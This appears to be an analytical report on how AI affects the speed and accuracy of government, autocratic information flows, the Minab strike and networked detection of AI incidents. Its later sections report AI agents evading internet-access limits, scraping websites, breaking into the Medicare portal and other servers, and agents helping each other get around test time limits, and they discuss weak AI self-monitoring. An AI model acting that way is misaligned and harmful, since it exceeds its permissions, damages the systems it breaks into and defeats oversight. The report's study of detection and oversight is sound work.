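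Other projects at the agency have waited for approval. The NRC postponed two draft guides on earthquake design by 17 months, to October 2026, for "internal review and approval". It published a proposed rule on very small reactors a week late because it was reviewing so many rule changes at once. If AI helps staff write more of them, the backlog could grow. The commission's chairman said in September 2026 that the overhaul of its rules would continue well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). By then, more than a year and a half will have passed since the executive order that demanded it.

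Other US agencies use AI mainly to process comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a generative tool that judges whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by topic and tone, according to SEJ. These tools could save weeks on a rule that attracts hundreds of thousands of comments. But comments are not votes, and after a tool correctly labels a 40-page engineering critique "opposed", staff still have to assess its arguments, which is most of the work.

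AI can help an agency write the required explanation of its decision but cannot shorten the comment period. AI can also make the explanation easier to attack in court, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires reasoned decisions and people generally cannot trace how current AI systems reach their conclusions. If an agency dismissed an objection because a model classed it as unimportant, the agency's lawyers might have no reason to give the judge.

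Agencies can partly avoid this problem by not disclosing their use of AI. Under the *presumption of regularity*, courts assume that officials did their jobs properly unless someone produces evidence that they did not. Bridget Dooling argues, in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, that this presumption was acceptable as long as one could assume agencies wrote their own rules. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and she thinks AI "undermines it completely". She accepts that AI can legitimately help with rulemaking but wants people to make the policy decisions.

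Secrecy may therefore protect a rule at first but endanger it later. Suppose an agency secretly has a model write the explanations for 20 rules, and an internal email later reveals that no official read the main objections to one rule. A court could send that rule back, and opponents of the other 19 would know what to look for. An agency that had disclosed its use of AI and recorded what its officials checked would have spent more time on each rule but would risk fewer of them. How courts will treat such cases is still uncertain.

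### Bills that take longer to repair than to write

By one account, AI drafting has made writing bills in Congress slower overall. The lawyers of the House Office of Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into bills, and congressional staff and outside groups now often send them text written by Claude or ChatGPT. One person who has advised the office told Politico that it spends more time fixing these drafts than it would spend writing the bills itself (Stan 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*).

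AI drafting could easily make a bill take longer. A lawyer who starts from a member's request decides how the bill should work and knows why each clause is there, but one who receives a finished-looking draft has to work out what the member wanted, whether the text does that, and whether each reference to existing law is correct. Suppose a bill takes a lawyer 10 hours to write from scratch, while a staff member can produce an AI draft in one hour that takes the lawyer 12 hours to repair. The staff member thinks the job went quickly, but the bill is ready three hours later than if the lawyer had written it from scratch.

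The evidence is thin, however. Politico's reporter spoke with eight current and former officials who have worked with the office, but the comparison of repair and drafting times comes from one anonymous adviser. To check it, the office would have to time its lawyers on similar bills with and without AI drafts. The result might change if the lawyers used AI themselves, since they know what a correct bill looks like.

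It is well documented that the office has little spare time. Its head, Warren Burke, testified in March 2026 that it had prepared 21,484 amendments and 30,494 bills in the 2023–2024 Congress, nearly three times as many bills as members introduced. Divided among the 78 attorneys it had in 2025, that workload would be more than six documents per attorney every week for two years. The number of attorneys has risen by 59% since the 2019–2020 Congress, but their average experience has fallen by 22%, and most have served for less than ten years. AI drafting was much less common in 2023–2024, so AI did not create this heavy workload, though it may now be increasing it.

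Hundreds of House members can each propose a bill, but they depend on one office to get the wording right. AI lets members and their staff write faster, but it has not given the office a faster way to check their drafts. A network that relies on a single reviewer can therefore have the same bottleneck as an agency.

### Backlogs

Some queues don't get worse. In the interview *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, the data scientist Nathan Sanders points out that tens of thousands of Americans die each year while waiting for disability benefits. Many benefit decisions are routine, and the government eventually approves a large share of applicants for some kinds of benefits. Analysis may be most of the work in these decisions, and a shortage of people to do it causes much of the wait.

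When an office has a backlog, a small gain in speed can save a lot of time. Suppose an office has 10,000 claims waiting, receives 1,000 new ones a week and decides 1,050. The backlog shrinks by 50 a week and will take 200 weeks to clear. If AI helps the staff decide 10% more claims, or 1,155 a week, the backlog shrinks by 155 a week and clears in about 65 weeks. The simple bottleneck formula leaves out this effect because it treats waiting time as fixed, but waiting time depends on how fast the staff decide claims.

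AI could also lengthen the backlog by making it easier to apply. If claims rose by 10% while the staff worked at their old speed, the backlog would grow by 50 claims a week. The House drafting office may be in this position, and the NRC could be too if companies start submitting AI-written applications.

Sanders would require the government to meet shorter deadlines for benefits but would not require it to use AI. An agency could meet them by hiring people, buying software or dropping a pointless step. The NRC's experience gives this approach some support, because its reviews became faster under a deadline while its AI tools were new or did not yet exist. But a deadline can also tempt officials to reject difficult claims quickly, and an AI system could repeat the same unfair decision thousands of times.

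### What happened to software

Programmers have used AI more intensively than most officials have, and their work leaves better records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise.

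Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. If every release needed the same work as before, and AI sped up only the coding, then coding would have been about 36% of the work. The rest of the work would be testing, review, deciding what to build and getting the product to customers. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%.

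That calculation probably overstates the bottleneck. If a company puts more changes into each release, its output rises by more than the number of releases does. Some of the extra code may also have been unnecessary, judging by the downloads. A regulator that writes three times as many pages can likewise produce pages that nobody needs.

The study by He and colleagues is more encouraging, because twice as many changes went through and the share later reversed did not rise. A constant share still means twice as many reversals in total, and it counts only the faults that somebody noticed and undid. The firm's management had also demanded the increase. As at the NRC, a new tool and an order from above arrived together, so it is unclear from the total how much of the increase the developers would have achieved with only one of them.

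Reversing a change is much easier in software than in government. A team can often withdraw bad code within minutes, so it can review code quickly and rely on finding some faults later. The NRC cannot try out a reactor license on a small share of the public first. If review already constrains software teams, whose mistakes are easier to reverse, agencies that license reactors or shut down companies' systems should expect it to constrain them more.

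### Could AI do the reviewing?

AI can both draft orders and review them. Suppose an agency has 100 draft orders, ten of which contain a serious mistake, and officials spend ten hours checking each. An AI reviewer flags 20 orders, including nine of the ten bad ones. If officials read only those 20, they spend 200 hours instead of 1,000, and one bad order goes out. Whether that is worse depends on how many bad orders officials used to miss. If they also caught nine out of ten, the agency has saved 800 hours without losing accuracy.

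Few agencies know how often their reviewers miss something, so they would have to measure that first. They would also need to check whether the AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the AI writer. If one model confuses safety limits with operating ranges, a second copy may miss the error. A different model, or a program that checks each number against the original engineering data, would be a better reviewer.

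Parts of this already exist. Gordian can find inconsistencies, which is a form of review, and the NRC's tool compares new applications with questions staff have asked before. If companies could run that comparison before applying, they might answer many of the questions in advance and avoid a round of letters. This would shorten the process without taking any decision away from the staff.

An agency could go further by letting an AI system's approval count as its own, at least for some decisions. The NRC does not allow this, no matter how good the system is. In its inventory of AI tools, the agency says they may not be used as a substitute for professional judgment, and its reactor permits still need a hearing and a vote.

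Private companies have fewer such obstacles. A software firm can let an AI reviewer approve code tomorrow and withdraw the permission if something breaks. A regulator may first have to propose a new rule, take comments and survive a lawsuit. Courts could take just as long to accept AI-written judgments, so not every part of a pluralist network would have this advantage. But of those who might respond to an AI incident, rival firms and private security teams could be the first to act without waiting for human review.

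## Whether AI gives leaders accurate information

A security team that lets an AI system act without human review gains time only if the system is right about what is happening. Suppose an agency takes T days to issue an order. A share e of its orders rest on false information and hit the wrong system, and the agency needs D days to discover each such mistake before it can start again. Its average response time is

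(T + eD) / (1 − e).

An agency that decides in 2 days, is wrong 30% of the time and needs 60 days to discover a mistake takes about 29 days on average to reach a correct decision. One that decides in 20 days and is wrong 5% of the time takes about 24 days, with the same delay in discovering mistakes. If both could discover their mistakes in 10 days, the first agency would take about 7 days and the second about 22. AI can make the decision time very short, and the comparison then depends mostly on how often leaders believe something false and for how long.

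### Why bad news does not reach the top

People hide bad news from anyone who can punish them for it. An official whose promotion depends on low crime figures has a reason to underreport crime, and a citizen who could lose a job for complaining will probably keep quiet. This problem differs from the limits that Hayek and Simon described, because the people who have the information could easily write it down and headquarters would have time to read it, but they don't send it.

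In 1998 the political economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that repression leaves a ruler less secure because it reduces information about discontent, a problem he called the "dictator's dilemma". *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) questions whether this holds. One reason for doubt is that citizens who hide their views from the ruler also hide them from each other, which makes a revolt harder to organize. A badly informed ruler may therefore be quite safe from the public, but will still respond badly to an epidemic or an industrial accident.

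*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) gives an example in which a faster channel did not help. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting diseases, which should have cut reporting time to almost nothing. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local authorities did not use the system. They punished a doctor who had warned about the illness and kept saying there were no new cases until important local political meetings were over.

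### A model of rulers and advisers

Gunitsky observes that dictators prefer loyal subordinates to talented ones, which raises the question of why a rational ruler would choose bad advice. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) answer this question with a model. A ruler who may be vulnerable to overthrow chooses between a safe policy, which lowers the ruler's payoff, and a risky one, which does not but is fatal if the ruler is vulnerable. Only an adviser can see the signs of danger, and the adviser's competence, θ, is the probability of reading them correctly.

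The opposition may reward the adviser for keeping quiet. Let R be that reward, w the wage for honesty, π the punishment for a lie if the ruler survives, and q the probability that the ruler is vulnerable. An adviser who has seen signs of danger lies when

R > w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ).

The reward needed to make an adviser lie falls as the adviser's competence, θ, rises. A competent adviser who sees danger is nearly certain that the ruler will lose power, and so has little fear of being punished for lying. A mediocre adviser might be mistaken about the danger, so lying is riskier.

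The table uses an invented case in which the ruler is vulnerable half the time, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 19. The rewards on offer average 2.5 and follow an exponential distribution, so large ones are rare.

| | Competent adviser (θ = 0.9) | Mediocre adviser (θ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest reward that buys a lie | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Chance of lying after seeing danger | 28% | 9% |
| Chance that the ruler loses power | 17% | 14% |
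| Chance that the ruler pays for the safe policy | 36% | 45% |
| Chance of a wrong decision of either kind | 21% | 23% |
| Ruler's average cost if losing power is twice as bad as paying for safety | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| The same if losing power is three times as bad | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The ruler does better with the competent adviser when losing power is only twice as bad as paying for safety. When it is three times as bad, the ruler prefers the mediocre adviser, even though that choice leads to more wrong decisions.

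Repression makes losing power more dangerous for a ruler. Executing a defeated rival reduces challenges for a while, but it gives whoever wins next good reason to execute the ruler. Because of this greater danger, the ruler picks less competent advisers and makes worse decisions. Egorov and Sonin call the result "degenerate autocracy". Under some conditions, their model also has an outcome in which winners spare losers and keep competent advisers.

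Advisers in this model lie because they hope for a reward from the next ruler, and harsher punishment for lying makes them more honest. In Wuhan, officials punished someone for telling the truth, which discourages honesty. A ruler therefore has to deal with both treachery and fear, and a threat that reduces treachery can increase fear if subordinates can't tell which reports will anger the ruler.

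The evidence for the model is mostly historical. Egorov and Sonin cite Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine and the Argentine junta's invasion of the Falkland Islands. They think such disasters happened because inner circles failed to warn the leader, not because of treason. These cases fit the theory, but Egorov and Sonin chose them for that reason. They acknowledge that the United States, a democracy, badly underestimated the costs of invading Iraq in 2003.

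### Whether monitoring can replace frightened officials

In principle, AI could spare rulers the choice between loyal and competent advisers. An AI adviser with nothing to gain from the ruler's fall has an R of zero, so in the model it would report every danger it detected, however competent it was. It also wouldn't fear demotion. Satellite images could show a factory fire, and electricity records could show a blackout, without any local official admitting to them. A ministry with direct access to an AI company's server logs might have learned of an agent's break-in months before the company was ready to report it.

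Farrell, Newman and Wallace reply that the data are already distorted when the AI receives them. During China's campaign against rural poverty, some officials met their targets by moving people from village homes into city apartments, where they fell back into poverty. An AI system that measured rural poverty would have recorded a success. AI can also reinforce the distortion. If police train a system on past arrests, it will flag people who resemble those they already arrest, and the resulting arrests will seem to confirm its predictions.

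Democracies make this mistake too, but there the people harmed by a biased system can protest, sue or vote against the government. Farrell and colleagues argue that closed systems lack these ways of exposing an error, so their leaders may not notice it until it has done serious damage. In the formula, AI might lower T for an autocracy while leaving D very long.

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, later called these arguments "plausibility claims" and cited the political scientist Eddie Yang, who had tested a similar idea. To approximate the tools of real censors, Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. In Yang's simulations, training on more censored posts barely improved the AI's accuracy. Adding Chinese-language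 posts from Twitter improved it significantly, because people there wrote things that Weibo users had learned not to say.

According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), more repression leaves less information in the training data, which makes the AI perform worse. Yang's later version, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the "authoritarian data problem". Adding foreign posts to the training data only partly solves it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that political discussion inside China has its own style and coded expressions, which posts on Western platforms may not share.

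This is the best available evidence that fear degrades the information leaders get from AI as well as from people, but it covers only one task, finding politically sensitive posts. A model that cannot predict what silent citizens think might still detect a chemical leak from sensor readings. Information about AI incidents falls somewhere between these two cases, because fear does not change what a server records, but a company that expects a ruinous fine for every incident has a reason to keep fewer logs.

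Leaders in open societies can also receive distorted information from abroad. Waight and Yang (2026) report in *Nature* that a state can influence AI systems it does not regulate when its media enter their training data. The study found more than three million Chinese-language documents linked to state-coordinated media in one public training dataset, and several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media 3% to almost 10% of the time, according to Fortune (2026). Repeating these phrases doesn't mean a model gives bad advice, but an agency that asks a commercial model about Chinese politics can't assume the answer is free of Chinese censorship.

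Even an accurate system can also produce mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is 99% accurate, it catches nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. At half an hour each, checking them all would take 5,000 hours. Officials can either skip the checks and punish thousands of people by mistake, or do them and lose most of the speed they bought the system for.

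Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. A system with 99.99% accuracy would flag only about 100 innocent people, and a small office could check those within two weeks. Their other objections would hold even with better AI. People who know about a monitoring system change their behavior, for instance by using new slang, which makes the system less accurate. Officials also still run the equipment and can falsify the data the state relies on. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' covid health codes red, falsely marking them as possibly infectious, to stop them from travelling to a protest.

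### An adviser that a ruler cannot punish

Even if AI gave a ruler excellent information, the ruler might become dependent on it. Harari, who elsewhere argues that AI may favor central rule, makes this objection in *Nexus* (2024). In one scenario, a security algorithm warns a dictator that his defense minister is about to stage a coup, and the dictator must decide whether to let it kill the minister. If he always agrees to such requests, whoever or whatever controls the algorithm's output effectively governs the country, but if he refuses, he risks being overthrown.

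Dictators have traditionally used fear to keep subordinates honest, as with the punishment π in Egorov and Sonin's model, but they cannot threaten a computer with prison. Harari adds that gaining control of a highly centralized state might require manipulating only one person, while in a democracy courts, legislators and the press would also be obstacles.

A technician who tampered with the algorithm, or an error in the algorithm itself, could produce the same scenario even if the AI had no ambitions of its own. A cautious ruler would compare the AI's warnings with other sources, such as a second AI system or human informants. The danger grows if the first system is right for several years and the ruler dismisses the people who could have checked it, because the ruler can still decide quickly but can no longer find out when a decision was a mistake.

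### The school in Minab

Open societies can also act quickly on false information. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, AI-enabled command and intelligence software. One strike hit a primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two American cruise missiles killed 157 people there, including 123 children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Other counts differ, and Iranian state media gave a higher one.

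In a Bloomberg investigation summarized by EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said one cause was that military files still labeled the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Maven recommended it for attack, and some staff at US Central Command trusted the system's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts.

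A US military intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the note and the military's computer systems did not share information properly, according to a Los Angeles Times report described by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, although the software for developing targets displayed such alerts (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

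The problem looks more like the bottleneck in software, where writing code became faster than checking it, than like concealment. Nobody in these reports hid the school out of fear. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. If a careful check of one site takes an analyst four hours, checking 1,000 sites takes 4,000 hours, or 500 analysts working an eight-hour day. Without that many analysts, planners have to attack fewer targets on the first day or check some less carefully. Planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war, but early checks go out of date.

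Accounts differ on how much to blame the AI. In March, sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people and outdated information. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt the label. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. That may well be true, but a person can make the final decision while doing little more than accepting the software's recommendation.

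Outdated records also contributed to disasters before AI. The US said an outdated database was one reason its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Nobody has established publicly whether analysts would have noticed the school if Maven had not recommended the site or if they had had more time. The role of Claude, the language model that Maven reportedly used, is also unclear. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops Claude, said in June that he did not know whether it had played any part in the strike, according to The Next Web.

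The investigation has been much slower than the attack. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site of a school. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, but the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November. Journalists, UN investigators and a member of Congress exposed or pursued much of the story. This partly supports Farrell and colleagues, since outsiders in an open society did bring the error to light. But the formula rests on the assumption that an agency can correct a mistake and start again, and the children's deaths could not be undone however quickly the error was found.

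### When two reviewers share one model

A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes, but how much this helps depends on who is allowed to act. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared a hierarchy, in which an investment project goes ahead only if both reviewers approve it, with a "polyarchy", in which either reviewer's approval is enough. The same reasoning applies to warnings of danger.

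Suppose two reviewers each recognize 80% of real dangers and raise a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases, and their errors are independent. If both have to agree before anyone acts, they act on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the dangers and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the harmless cases. If either can act alone, they miss a danger only when both overlook it, so they act on 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% of the dangers, but also on 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the harmless cases.

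The better arrangement depends on how common real dangers are and how harmful each kind of error is. Out of 1,000 warnings, ten of them real, letting either reviewer act stops about three more dangers than requiring both to agree, but causes about 178 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if missing a danger is at least 56 times as bad as a false alarm. If 100 of the 1,000 warnings are real, the threshold falls to about five times. Disconnecting a server for an hour is therefore a good candidate for letting either reviewer act, while an irreversible action such as a missile strike is a better candidate for requiring both to agree.

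These results depend on the reviewers making different mistakes, which is less likely if both use the same AI model. Suppose the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict in some share of cases and judges independently in the rest.

| Share of repeated verdicts | Both must agree: dangers acted on | Both must agree: false alarms | Either suffices: dangers acted on | Either suffices: false alarms |
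|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 1% | 96% | 19% |
| 50% | 72% | 5.5% | 88% | 14.5% |
| 100% | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |

In the last row, the two arrangements perform the same, and no better than a single reviewer. An agency that requires two signatures has lost most of its protection against false alarms, and a pair of independent auditors has lost its better chance of noticing a danger. Members of a larger network will also miss the same dangers if they all rely on one model, however many of them must agree before they act.

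Shared data can cause the same harm as a shared model. At Minab, a second analyst who consulted the same old record would probably have approved the target too, but one who compared recent satellite images with older ones might have stopped the strike. Egorov and Sonin's rulers also benefit from independent sources, because when two advisers receive separate signals, each knows that the other may tell the truth. Lying becomes riskier, so the ruler can risk employing more competent advisers. If both advisers pass on the output of one AI system, the ruler has only one source of information.

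## Whether dispersed actors can detect problems and act together

A leader with one source of information can easily miss a danger that any of twenty independent observers might spot. But AI may help much more with noticing a danger than with getting enough people to act on it.

### The first alarm and the tenth

In an invented example, twenty monitors, among them auditors, security firms and newspapers, watch for dangerous AI agents. Each has a 1% chance a day of noticing a new one, so a monitor working alone would need 100 days on average. With twenty of them watching, the first notices after about 100/20 = 5 days. Now suppose the agent can do serious harm until ten monitors have blocked it, and that each acts only on what it has seen for itself. After the first monitor notices, nineteen are left, so the second takes another 100/19 days on average, the third another 100/18, and so on. The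 tenth notices after

100 × (1/20 + 1/19 + … + 1/11) ≈ 67 days.

An AI tool that doubled each monitor's daily chance of noticing the agent would halve both figures. Sharing alarms that the others trust would reduce the second figure much more. If the others take three days to check the first monitor's evidence and block the agent, ten of them will have acted by about day 8. Without shared alarms, each monitor's daily chance would have to rise about eightfold to match that. The others might wait for three separate alarms, because acting on any single one brings the false alarms that Sah and Stiglitz described. Even then, ten would have acted by about day 19.

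| Arrangement | First monitor notices (days) | Ten monitors ready to act (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent monitors | 5 | 67 |
| The same, each twice as likely to notice | 2.5 | 33 |
| Four groups of five, each group sharing a model and data | 25 | 58 |
| All twenty sharing one model and the same data | 100 | 100 |
| Independent, but all act three days after the first alarm | 5 | 8 |
| Independent, but all act three days after the third alarm | 5 | 19 |

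The two rows on sharing assume that monitors with the same model and data notice the same things on the same day. Four groups of five therefore raise the first alarm no sooner than four independent monitors would. The tenth monitor is ready slightly sooner than if all twenty were independent, because members of a group notice together. But the table also assumes that every model eventually detects the agent, and a blind spot in a shared model could mean that nobody notices it.

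### How one discovery led to others

In outside investigations of OpenAI's agents in 2026, the first discovery was similarly slow and later ones were much faster. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents had used a web security service to get around limits on their internet access, and linked at least some of this activity to OpenAI. The evidence goes back possibly to November 2025 and at least to 6 March 2026, 201 days before it was published on 23 September.

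The search took only weeks, according to the Ukrainian article *Протягом місяців агенти OpenAI атакували онлайн-бази даних* (Сизов, 2026). The research lab Transluce began it after another group discovered an obscure forum where agents helped each other get around time limits in tests. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) describes a faster investigation by a third group, the forensics start-up Asymmetric Security. The start-up began investigating after reports about the Australian government and the US Department of Education. Within days it reported that the agents had taken data, most of it public, from 55 websites, including those of the FBI's crime data explorer and the Mayo Clinic.

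The later groups knew what to look for and had months of evidence to examine. That is how a trusted alarm is supposed to work, although these groups were investigating the agents, not stopping them. The speed of the later discoveries may also be misleading, because groups that searched and found nothing are less likely to make the news.

Even with AI to help, the company that runs an agent can also struggle to find its misbehavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. In July, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The search had missed some transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, an independent nonprofit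 that evaluates AI, and found that they contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The company found no further incidents as serious as the first four. AI can therefore search on a scale that no human team could match. But the earlier search failed because it never covered the right transcripts, and the company noticed the gap while preparing to show its records to someone else. Using Claude to review Claude's behavior also has a weakness, since the reviewer may have the same flaws as the model it is checking.

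### What forecasting contests measure

Forecasting bots are among the best-tested AI tools that outsiders can build and use. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with the ten best bots in its contest. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, on another test, AI has probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records.

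A small newspaper or audit firm could therefore get forecasts that once required a panel of experts, though so could a ministry.

The contest also suggests that adding members to a network does not by itself improve its judgment. All 274 bots together scored about 12 points per question worse than the professionals, while the team of the top ten almost matched them, probably because the weaker bots pulled the larger team's forecasts away from the truth. Combining forecasts can also hide warnings of rare dangers. If nine forecasters put the chance of an attack at 2% and one who has seen something unusual puts it at 60%, their average is 7.8%. Someone who reads only the average will probably not ask the tenth forecaster for an explanation.

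A high score in such a contest is weak evidence that a bot would notice a new danger, which requires realizing that there is something to ask about. The contest supplies the questions, and each one describes a possible event, gives a deadline and specifies how to decide the answer. One typical question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Few people had reason to ask in April whether AI agents were sending their traffic through a web security service, and a bot that would have answered correctly was no use to people who did not think to ask.

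Forecasts are more useful after the first alarm, when others have to decide whether to trust it. A hospital that hears about an attack elsewhere could ask how likely the same agent is to reach its servers within a week, and disconnect them if the probability is high enough. To test how well bots notice problems, researchers could give them a stream of ordinary reports with a few real incidents hidden among them. They could then record how many incidents each bot raised without prompting, how long it took, and how many false alarms it raised.

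### Access to the facts

Better analysis does little to help people who cannot see the evidence. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic illustrate this well because METR had different access each time.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the evidence inadequate. A survey of how staff used the models was too small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. AI could help almost anyone with access to the document find faults of this kind.

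Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even with the best AI, a reader who had only the public version would have found that conclusion harder to reach. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it redacted nothing.

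By November METR had seen much more, including a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. It added that Anthropic's models of 15 July might plausibly have already crossed an early warning threshold. Access made this finding possible, but METR published it 113 days after that date.

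Others in the network also had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that its release could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state how far they depended on the redacted material. But METR noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which made a second opinion especially useful, and rival labs and journalists could not check it. Forethought's proposed tools for confidential verification might one day let more reviewers examine such evidence without copying it.

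An evaluator that runs its own tests depends less on what a company chooses to share. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unsanctioned behavior by Claude Mythos 5 after testing the model itself. But outsiders need access to a model to test it, and they may have to wait for access to the newest ones.

### What the Medicare breach would have taken to find

The breach of the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 was easy to understand once somebody described it. According to documents that Information Age examined, the agent first failed to get data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got the portal's server to run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of the program files, listed others, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI described most of this in its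 email of 10 September and offered supporting evidence.

Outsiders using public data came close to detecting the successful break-in at the Medicare portal. Cable and colleagues found three attempted hacks, including one on the Institute of Health and Welfare, but not the break-in itself. The clearest evidence of the break-in was in OpenAI's own records.

The agency that ran the portal might have found the breach without OpenAI. Programs that report unexpected new files on a server are much older than language models, and one of them might have flagged the test file the same day. The security researcher Ax Sharma, quoted in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), thought the most important lesson was how long both OpenAI and the government took to detect the incident. Sharma advised organizations to install dedicated monitoring of their agents' actions at runtime.

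A simple law requiring OpenAI to warn the victim within three days of documenting the incident would also have helped, because the email would have arrived at least 26 days sooner.

The Australian public learned about the breach on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it and criticized both OpenAI's delay and its use of a general mailbox. An agency had known for almost two weeks by then. Some secrecy was reasonable while staff repaired the portal, because publishing the weakness would have helped other attackers. But in the tabled messages, government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. In a network, such an announcement alerts everyone else to check their own systems. Asymmetric Security began its investigation only after reports of this kind had appeared.

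### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees often know about a company's problems before outsiders do, so whether outsiders detect them depends partly on what employees feel free to say. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both accounts of why they were dismissed.

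OpenAI says it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust". It says an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.

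The public evidence does not settle which account is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if the recipient is a safety evaluator. But the researchers also fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen under either account, because employees who do not know exactly what the three did wrong may share less than the rules allow.

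Suppose ten of the twenty monitors in the invented example rely on tips from employees. If the tips stop and those ten no longer notice anything, the first alarm comes after 10 days on average instead of 5. Nobody has measured whether the dismissals had such an effect at OpenAI. A clear written rule about what staff may tell an evaluator would reduce the risk and make real breaches easier to prove.

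### AI mediators and negotiators

Actors who know about the same danger may still disagree about what to do. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with AI as a mediator, which tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system selected a statement with broad predicted support. The members then criticized the statement, and the first model revised it.

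More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members' views often moved closer together. That advantage is modest, but useful if an AI can serve thousands of groups at once. However, the task was much easier than agreeing on a response to an emergency, because members only had to endorse a paragraph, with no consequences for themselves. Five companies deciding which of them should shut down a profitable service would have strong reasons to reject even a statement they all found fair.

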